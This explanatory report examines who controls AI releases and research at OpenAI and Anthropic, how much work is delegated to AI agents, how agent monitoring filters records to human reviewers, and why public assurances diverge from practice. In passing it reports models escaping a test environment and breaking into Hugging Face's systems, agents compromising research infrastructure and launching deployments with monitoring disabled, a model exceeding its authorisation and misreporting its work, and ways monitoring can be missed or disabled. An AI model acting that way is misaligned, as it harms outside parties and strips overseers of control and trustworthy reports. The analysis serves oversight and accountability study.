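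The memorandum does not make clear whether a release needs the committee's approval or whether the committee can only halt it. One paragraph gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security, while another confirms its authority to halt a release. If approval is required, a release has to wait until the committee finishes its review; otherwise, it goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. OpenAI has not published the separate contract that sets out the approval right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, says the company has also not explained which decisions it counts as being about safety and security.

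#### Whether the committee's power would survive

OpenAI's directors had no such agreement to support them in 2023. California's attorney general can now take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own. Executives who ignored an order from the committee would risk a lawsuit as well as a conflict with their board. The attorney general would first have to learn that they had ignored it, but he is entitled to see the unpublished contract and to meet senior people from the company every quarter.

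The memorandum requires OpenAI to warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't stop the foundation's board from replacing a member whose decisions the board dislikes. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

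The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least one more director to do the same within a year (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, and he attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Two such directors are better than one, but they are still a small minority.

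Kolter may attend every meeting of the commercial board and must receive any safety information that board gets. This is better than learning about a product from Twitter, but he and his colleagues serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though OpenAI may have provided help without announcing it. The foundation could also demand more help, because the memorandum gives its board the final decision on what resources it reasonably needs. Its chair, Bret Taylor, may not see a need. He testified at the trial that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

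The power to stop a release also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI was still testing the models, so no release decision could have prevented the attack. The committee's remit covers development, and OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee's members about earlier escapes.

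### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. According to its prospectus, control is divided between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

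The seven founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, which owns a single special share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* also notes. One of the seven, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

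Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trust does not manage the company's daily operations. Its main power is to replace some or all of its four directors with people who will vote to stop the release, and the founders' 50.1 per cent would not help them block this. But the trustees would have to learn of the plan, find willing directors and get them onto the board before the launch. Much like OpenAI's board in 2023, the new majority would then have the legal authority to act but face opposition from a popular chief executive.

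The four directors might object unprompted, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* It is unclear who would prevail if they disagreed with the executives. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board.

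A reader of Anthropic's prospectus can work out who elects each director but not who can stop a launch. This gap doesn't prove that Anthropic has no internal rule, because a prospectus is mainly about money and votes. OpenAI's memorandum is more specific about who can stop a launch, although Anthropic's trust is more independent of the commercial board than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are.

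The trust's own position is also hard to assess. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), Yoshino and Lemos complained that its governing agreement was not public, that trustees served terms of only one year, and that shareholders kept poorly understood powers to override it. One-year terms could make it easy to remove a troublesome trustee without a dismissal, depending on who controls reappointment. Frazier called the reliance on a few trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore care about the company's mission or be reluctant to oppose its founders.

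### Meta's Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down bind Meta, but Meta may reject its broader recommendations. By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part, though a partial adoption may leave out expensive measures.

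Meta's Oversight Board has used its binding power more than 200 times and still has it, whereas most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats after using theirs once. But Meta hosts billions of posts and loses almost nothing by obeying a ruling to restore one, while halting a major AI model could cost its developer a large part of a year's income. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey an order to halt a major model.

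Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but argue that the same protections would still be useful, including funding the company cannot withdraw, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for good cause, and published decisions with reasons. The first three would help a body survive an unpopular decision. OpenAI's memorandum does not give the safety committee's members fixed terms, protect them from removal, or require the committee to publish its decisions. Publishing an order would show outsiders whether the company obeyed it, though it would not make the order more binding.

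### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

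The model was worse in these respects than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account in Greek, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at completing demanding tasks without help. Somebody at OpenAI weighed this improvement against the model's faults and decided not to release it.

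The public record does not identify the person who decided to shelve the model. Rai reports that "OpenAI" shelved it, and Reporter.gr reports that "the company" made the decision. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which draws on CNBC, also names only OpenAI. Jain explained the decision, but these reports do not attribute it to Jain, Altman or the committee.

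The announcement is consistent with several accounts of what happened. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against a release and Altman may have agreed. Or he may have decided before he received any advice. Kolter's committee may also have halted the model, or let executives know that it would, and left the company to announce the result. The first account is a reasonable guess because it follows the normal course under the Preparedness Framework, but the framework's rules aren't evidence of what people did in September.

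OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Researchers and government officials had been calling for stronger oversight since the attack on Hugging Face, and Altman had just endorsed a proposal to slow the development of new models. A company in that position might have shelved a model with known faults even without a safety committee. OpenAI also gave up less than it may seem by shelving the model, because it had introduced two others, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said more would follow soon.

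The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but it isn't evidence that anyone can stop a release Altman wants, because nobody has reported that he wanted this one to go ahead. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any decision signed by Altman or his designee, and the committee's minutes would help to show who decided. Even the dates of these documents would help. For example, if the committee first discussed the model after Altman had rejected it, its members probably did little more than ratify his choice.

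### Whether an unused veto is an empty one

A committee that never blocks a release may still have real power, because executives who expect a refusal may fix a model, or abandon it, before the committee sees it. Aghion and Tirole allowed for this when they warned that subordinates hold back proposals they expect their superiors to reject.

To settle the argument, an investigator would have to compare what the proposer put forward with what he originally wanted, because counting refusals is not enough. In the earlier example of Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposer who knows what the approver wants is never refused, whether the fallback is 10 or 3, but the approver's veto changes the outcome only when the fallback is 3.

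The defenders' reply works only if executives believe that a refusal would hold. Suppose a chief executive thinks the committee would refuse a risky model with probability q, and that a refusal would stand with probability s. A successful release is worth G to him, and an attempt that the committee stops costs him C in delay and embarrassment. If he presses ahead, he gains G with probability 1 − qs and loses C with probability qs. He will hold the model back only if:

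qs > G / (G + C)

If a company's leader would gain as much from releasing a model as he would lose from a failed attempt, a committee's veto deters him only if its chance of blocking the release exceeds 50 per cent. A committee that is 90 per cent certain to refuse, but whose refusals stand only half the time, has a 45 per cent chance of blocking it, so he goes ahead. If he would gain four times as much as he would lose, the chance has to exceed 80 per cent. The same veto may therefore deter him from releasing a minor model but not a very profitable one.

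At OpenAI, executives probably had a low estimate of s after the events of 2023, and the memorandum should have raised it. Halting a model is also milder than dismissing a chief executive, and staff have less reason to revolt when they keep their leader and their jobs. But if executives defied the committee, the foundation's board might have to resort to removing people, which failed in 2023.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this from the transcript and calls it encouraging, which carries some weight because the campaign is otherwise critical of the committee's oversight. But Kolter was describing a committee he chairs, and the public does not know which models he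 meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime.

His evidence makes it hard to argue that the committee approves everything immediately. But it cannot show that the committee would prevail in a serious conflict, because he says there has not been one. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respected the committee's authority, or because a short wait mattered little to them.

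OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing, for each model, the launch date executives first proposed, the committee's questions, and any later changes to the date or safeguards. It would be harder to find cases where executives dropped a plan before the committee heard of it, because the only trace might be an email in which someone predicts that Kolter will object.

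## How much AI companies have delegated to their own AI systems

AI agents now do much of the work of building the models that executives and boards approve for release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though those systems are not yet fully autonomous.

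A company can delegate three things to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding. Pistillo and colleagues organise their November 2026 report for Apollo Research around this division. Doing the work includes writing code, preparing training data and running experiments. Reviewing includes checking the results and watching the agents for harmful behaviour. Deciding includes setting direction (choosing which questions to pursue and which options to prepare) and authorising consequential steps, such as an expensive training run.

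Suppose a lab wants to know whether removing duplicate web pages from its training data would make a model better at mathematics. One AI agent writes the program and runs twenty small experiments, and another checks the results. A researcher chose the question, and her manager will decide whether to use the cleaned data for the next large model. The lab has delegated the work and the review, but people still make the decisions. A lab could also let an agent choose the question and have people run the experiments, so we can't tell who decides from the amount of work agents do alone.

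### Automation levels

Epoch AI, a research organisation, devised a scale for how much of a task AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) compares the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | A researcher writes the program, runs the experiments and analyses the results |
| AL1 | Assists a little | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
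| AL2 | Assists more | The AI writes a short piece of code to her specification |
| AL3 | "Collaborates": does large parts under close direction | An agent writes the program and runs the tests she lists, and she puts the results together |
| AL4 | "Leads": does most of the task from a high-level request | She asks whether duplicates matter. The agent designs and runs the experiments, and she corrects it once and approves its report |
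| AL5 | Works fully autonomously | An agent notices the duplicates, tests a remedy and puts it into use with nobody involved |

IT之家 lists AI assistance as a single category between AL0 and AL3, so the difference of degree between the AL1 and AL2 examples is only plausible.

The scale measures who does a task, not how much influence the supervisor has. A task would be rated AL4 whether the researcher supervising the agent questions every result and sends half of them back or approves whatever arrives.

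### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company also said that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part it measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work is at or above AL3, a level at which people still direct the AI closely. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that this figure includes the 26 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the work is therefore at AL3.

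Some news coverage blurred these categories. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) says Claude takes part "in some way" in more than 90 per cent of tasks. That phrase would also cover a chatbot explaining an error message, so the share of tasks with any AI involvement could be even higher.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, produced the ratings. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

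Using a separate rater gives some protection against careless research, but two copies of Claude may make the same mistake. Both copies also depend on written records. If two researchers settle the design of an experiment over lunch and Claude writes it up, the records will make Claude's part look larger than it was. If staff use Claude without mentioning it, its part will look smaller than it was. Anthropic could estimate both errors by asking the people who did a sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's answers. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics.

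The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent may also exaggerate how much more independent Claude became. The index counts tasks that have crossed the line between AL3 and AL4. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them across it within a few months. The meaning of "26 per cent" also depends on how much each task counts. Fixing a minor bug and designing a new training method are both tasks, but delegating only the first kind gives up much less control.

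### Agents and people at OpenAI

OpenAI measures delegation by comparing its agents' running time with human labour. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full workday under this measure.

In September OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Among the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI made this measurement itself and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. An intervention might be a vital correction or a small hint, so the figure doesn't measure how much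 people changed.

OpenAI makes a broader claim about decisions. It says, "People still set our research priorities", and adds that people judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. The statement describes OpenAI's practice and does not set out a rule requiring it. Fortune (2026) reported it as a careful assurance that humans remain in charge.

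The closest measurement in OpenAI's document is that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the tokens (pieces of text) its agents produce. This is weak evidence that people do the planning. An agent may need thousands of tokens to write a program but only a few dozen to choose which program to write, so even an agent that chose every experiment would use most of its tokens for other work. A more useful measure would be how much computing power agents are allowed to use for experiments without asking anyone, which Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report.

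OpenAI has better evidence that it can pause work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell sharply. On 7 August OpenAI further restricted its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by another 59.2 per cent.

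These orders clearly had an effect, although OpenAI does not identify the people who gave them. They had less effect on the overall pace of research. The August restrictions stopped much of the work on one model, but researchers found other uses for most of the computing power. Computing for other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

### How few records reach a person

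In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint describes two automated systems that watch them. An online monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. An offline monitor examines transcripts of what agents have done. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

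Infobae reports that the offline monitor flags one or two cases in a thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's agents produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, so people review about one in one to two million. They infer from OpenAI's reporting that it escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding runs for review. These rates are Apollo's calculations from the companies' figures, and neither company has publicly let an outsider count the records for this purpose.

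In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01 per cent of the agents' activity. The body of the report refers more precisely to "dedicated human safety review", which leaves out other kinds of review, such as a researcher outside the safety team reading the results of an experiment she asked for. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which would be hard to explain if people looked at almost nothing the agents produced.

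#### Whether fifty reviews a week can be enough

A company can reasonably argue that people need to read only a few transcripts if the automated filter finds the right ones. Reading 50 million transcripts a week at ten minutes each would take more than 200,000 full-time staff. If 100 of those transcripts involved serious misconduct, a random sample of 50 would have about a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them.

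A good filter does far better. If there were only ten serious cases and all were among the 50 that people read, the reviewers could catch every one. With 100 serious cases, they would miss at least half that week, though they might notice a pattern and correct its cause. If the filter missed the same problems as the agents, the reviewers might see none of the serious cases. People would read the same tiny share of the records each time, so the share alone is not enough to judge whether the oversight is adequate.

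People catch a serious case only if it gets through every stage. Suppose monitors cover 90 per cent of activity and flag 90 per cent of the serious cases they cover. Later automated checks pass on 90 per cent of those, and human reviewers recognise 90 per cent of what reaches them. People then catch about 66 per cent of all serious cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though each stage looks reliable.

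The companies have published more about how much AI activity they monitor than about the summarising and human review that follow. Anthropic says its online monitor checks all agent actions on its most-used platform, and OpenAI says it covers "most" settings in which it deploys its models. But Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the later steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo, which has tested automated monitors for both companies, proposes testing the human reviewers as well.

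Anthropic also argues that individual agents rarely misbehave, but warns that the consequences may grow as it automates more. If misconduct is rare, 50 reviews a week may be plenty. But Anthropic relies partly on the same monitors to know how often agents misbehave, so misconduct would also look rare if the monitors missed it. The company has also acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

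Even a filter that works does not stop an agent by itself. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after the review began.

Anthropic's offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and automated checks deal with nearly all of them. People review 50 cases in an ordinary week, but that doesn't show how many they could review in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo therefore go too far when they suggest that an incident with 5,000 flags could take years to clear at that rate. They concede in a footnote that reviewers might speed up, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident.

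### Apollo's account of who decides

According to the summary of Apollo's report, the rise to 26 per cent means that AI companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions to AI, including those on safety assessments and model deployment. The body of the report calls decision-making "the least advanced" of the three parts and says consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control.

The body of ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) is closer to the evidence than its headline. A person still supervises and approves the tasks that Claude "leads", so Anthropic could have handed over a quarter of its tasks without giving Claude authority to release anything. The article also quotes an Anthropic co-founder summarizing an outside assessment by the research group METR, which concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions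 to model training on its own.

But the evidence that people make the final decisions isn't strong either. Pistillo and colleagues state that people still make go/no-go decisions, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a 2024 OpenAI announcement about its safety practices. A policy can show who has formal authority over a release, but not how much that person relied on an agent's recommendation.

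AI companies may have delegated more of direction-setting than of authorisation to their AI systems. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company described direction-setting as the only meaningful role left to a human. Apollo's definition of direction-setting includes choosing which experiments to run, so by that definition the agents had taken over part of it. Because Anthropic and Apollo use the term differently, a company could truthfully claim that people set the direction even after agents had begun to make many of the choices that determine where the research goes.

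The claim that agents increasingly shape high-level decisions would be easier to defend than the one in Apollo's summary. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents already generate tests for new models and help to analyse the results. As with the analysts in Anthropic's trial, this work could influence an executive's final decision, but we cannot tell from the trial how often this happens when AI companies approve their own models.

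### What an average can hide

Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and it reports that agents lead 26 per cent of the tasks. The figure would be the same whether agents led two or three tasks in every project, leaving people closely involved in all of them, or led every task in two projects and six elsewhere.

Delegation is riskier when it is concentrated in projects where agents lead every task. One agent's conclusions become the next agent's instructions, so an early mistake can pass through the whole project. People may still approve each piece, but nobody has done enough of the work to know where it might have gone wrong. If the project is meant to improve the agents, the mistake could carry over into the next model.

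Anthropic says that no measured part of its work is fully autonomous, but this does not completely rule out a project run without people. Its index groups work by type of task, such as writing code or analysing results, and a single project involves many types. If one project in fifty ran at AL5 throughout, its tasks would be a small part of each category, and every category might still be rated AL3. Anthropic may have no such project, but the averages would not show it if it did.

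Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish the level for each category and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag would be more useful, because even a detailed breakdown by category could hide a single automated project.

### Decisions that companies will not delegate

A non-delegable decision is one that an organisation commits to reserving for people. AI companies have published rules about who approves a release, but Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions the companies would treat as non-delegable however capable their agents became. In an amended prospectus filed on 2 November, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it has not specified which decisions. OpenAI's statement about what people "still" decide describes current practice and includes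 no commitment to continue it.

Apollo suggests candidates including running costly training, deploying a model inside the company, retiring a model and weakening the oversight of agents in any way. Internal steps belong on such a list because an incident like the attack on Hugging Face can happen before a company decides whether to release a model.

One obstacle to measuring delegation is the lack of a standard list of decisions to track. Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power to a project, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. It is also hard to define which decisions are reserved for humans. If a company requires human approval for every training run above a certain cost, an agent could still launch many smaller ones.

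Speed probably matters too. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If people need H days for their part of a project, and agents do work that would take people W days k times faster, the project takes:

T = H + W/k

If a project needs 100 days of human work and agents work ten times as fast, handing over the first ten days of work cuts the total to 91 days, a speed-up of about 10 per cent. Once only ten days of human work remain, the project takes 19 days. Handing those over as well cuts it to ten, a speed-up of 90 per cent. A company in a race therefore has the strongest reason to give away the last decisions people keep. A public commitment would make it harder to give them away, so the public has good reason to want one, and companies probably want to avoid it for the same reason.

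Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input. This helps explain the pressure to delegate more, but the waiting is not necessarily wasteful, because people may need some of that time to think about what the agent has proposed.

A public list of the decisions reserved for people would also make failures easier to recognise. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If OpenAI had put that decision on such a list, the launches would clearly have broken its commitment. Without a list, outsiders can see that something went wrong, but not whether OpenAI had meant a person to make the decision.

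## Why public statements and practice differ

Suppose the head of Ms Reed's benefits agency tells a newspaper that "an officer decides every claim", and an auditor then finds that officers approve whatever the software recommends. This doesn't prove that he lied. He may not have known what his officers were doing, or he may have used words vague enough to stay true. The statement may also have been accurate when he made it, before practice changed.

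### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| He lied | He had read a report on the officers' approvals before the interview | Nobody had told him, and he corrected himself once somebody did |
| He did not know | No report on the subject ever reached him | He had received one, or had stopped staff from preparing one |
| He was vague | Asked what "decides" means, he answers that an officer clicks "approve" | He gives a definition that the auditor's findings contradict |
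| Practice changed | Old files show officers reaching their own conclusions | Old files show the same automatic approvals as today's |

An investigator should ask the head for the definition before revealing the findings, or the head can pick one that fits them. The investigator also needs dates, because a report that reached the head a week after the interview does not show that he lied in it. Repeating the claim after reading the report would show that he lied. Practice can also change quickly. A statement in February 2026 that Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research tasks would have been right at the time but badly out of date by August.

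The explanations can overlap. A leader who suspects the truth and declines an audit to avoid learning it is partly lying and partly ignorant. Minutes of the meeting where he declined it would be the best evidence of this.

### Crediting AI with people's work

Leaders also make the opposite false claim, that AI does work people actually do. In two American cases from 2025, the authorities described internal records that outsiders rarely see.

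Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose app promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site with a single tap. He raised more than $40 million and told investors that the app was "able to transact online without human intervention", apart from some unusual cases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the AI completed effectively none of the purchases. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed them by hand, and simple bots helped from late 2021.

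Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret and falsely called it a trade secret. Companies also have honest reasons to keep figures confidential, so secrecy alone would prove little. But Saniger was lying if he knew what the dashboard showed while he was telling investors the opposite.

It is less clear how the practice first came to light. Citing the prosecutors' announcement, Gánem (2025) writes in *Nate App Founder Charged With Fraud for Faking AI Use* that a 2022 investigation found workers in the Philippines and Romania, but the announcement mentions neither the investigation nor Romania. Investment Executive's *Startup CEO charged in AI washing case* reports that Nate ran out of money in January 2023, after the exposure, and sold its assets.

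In April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought a parallel civil case, alleging that he misled investors from spring 2019 to December 2022 (SEC, 2025). These are accusations, and the law presumes him innocent unless prosecutors prove them. Boing Boing's *Tech bro's "anti-fraud" AI actually just regular old fraud* (2025) reports that, in a similar case, a court sentenced Paul Roberts, chief executive of the advertising company Kubient, who had employees invent reports to convince auditors and investors that its AI could detect fraud.

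#### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), at restaurants that used Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India then entered every order by hand. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70 per cent of orders.

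Messages from Presto executives are strong evidence that some of them knew this. In January 2022 one wrote to another that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans". A year later an executive objected that the company was quoting such figures to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC does not identify who wrote or approved the false filings. It did not need to prove that anyone had lied, because negligence is enough to violate the rule it applied.

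Ignorance also played a part. Until September 2022, every unit Presto had installed ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto made the same claim about those units without understanding in detail how much human work they needed. Nobody at the company was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate.

Presto was vague as well. It reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, and an analyst who covered its shares took this to mean that no person had intervened in those orders. Presto counted only intervention by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in the Philippines typed in still counted as non-intervention. Even by this definition, the average rate across restaurants with Presto's own technology was only 85 per cent when the company disclosed it in December 2023.

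In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the rules. The settlement involved no payment, and the SEC took the company's poor finances into account (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). A week earlier, Presto had announced the sale of its assets to investors who would run the business privately (Presto, 2025).

Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. That proves little, because the SEC then had a policy of settling such cases only if the other side agreed not to deny the allegations publicly. The agency dropped that policy in May 2026, as Nutter's *Securities Enforcement Update* (2026) explains. The executives' messages and the company's later filings are better evidence for the findings.

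Presto's executives relied on people to keep the orders accurate. A benefits agency would advertise this as a safeguard, but Presto was trying to persuade investors that it was an automation company. Knowing what an audience wants to hear therefore helps predict whether a leader will exaggerate the role of people or of automation.

### Decoupling

A gap between a public account and daily practice can also last for years without anyone intending to deceive. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained that organisations depend on support from funders, regulators and the public. They win some of it by adopting departments, procedures and job titles that outsiders consider proper, whether or not these help with the work. Enforcing the procedures strictly would slow everybody down and produce a public record of inefficiency and inconsistency. Many organisations avoid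 this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outside approval while staff do the work in another way.

Ms Reed's agency has to show that officers decide claims, and it also has to get through sixty claims per officer each day. It can do both if it keeps the approval step and nobody looks closely at what officers do at that step.

Meyer and Rowan describe several habits that protect such an arrangement. Managers leave the work to professionals and avoid inspecting it. They set vague goals and collect little information about results. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats instead of those it cures. Inspections become ceremonies. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and accrediting agencies often cooperate, because they also find it easier to accept credentials at face value. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly, which Meyer and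 Rowan call the "logic of confidence and good faith". They also noticed that anyone from a government to an individual teacher may claim to decide what schools teach.

These habits make honest misstatements likely. An agency head whose managers never inspect the approvals will not know that officers have stopped reading the files. If the agency has never defined "decide", he can use the word loosely without noticing. And officers may have read each file carefully when they had twenty a day, then gradually stopped as the number rose, while the rule stayed the same.

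Meyer and Rowan also help explain why leaders rarely admit the gap. An organisation that openly says its structure does not match its work undermines the support the structure was meant to win. For example, British law lets a computer make many benefit decisions, but a minister may still prefer to say that officers make them.

An investigator who suspects decoupling can ask the agency for its own figures on what its reviewers do. An agency that has given confident assurances for years but never measured this fits the theory well, although it may have lacked the money to do so. Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical, so it does not show how common such agencies are.

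### The moral crumple zone

Decoupling can leave an officer answerable for decisions she barely influenced. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how people end up in this position after accidents. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

Elish's main historical example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so operators relied on another reading and wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed human error. Yet managers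 had let a problem with clogged filters continue and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that news coverage treated them as if they had controlled the plant.

After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators reported two months later that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The driver may also have been looking down.

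Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, which is a reason to distrust early accounts of who was in control. However, she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and she studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

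When leaders assure the public that a person always makes the final decision, they also tell the public in advance whom to blame. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

### How much an assurance should change a listener's mind

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people decide at a certain agency. An official there then says, "Humans decide." He would say this with probability 0.99 if it were true and 0.95 if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability that the claim is true now that he has made it:

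P(true | said) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The official's statement should raise the listener's belief only from 50 to 51 per cent, because he would very probably have made it even if it were false. He is about 1.04 times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Ten officials who reached the same view independently would raise the belief to about 60 per cent, but if all ten are repeating a press office's line, the other nine add almost nothing to the first.

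Refusing to make the claim would be far more informative than making it. The official stays silent with probability 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, so his silence should lower the listener's belief in the claim from 50 to about 17 per cent. This is a good reason to directly ask officials who have not volunteered an answer.

#### Penalties for false statements

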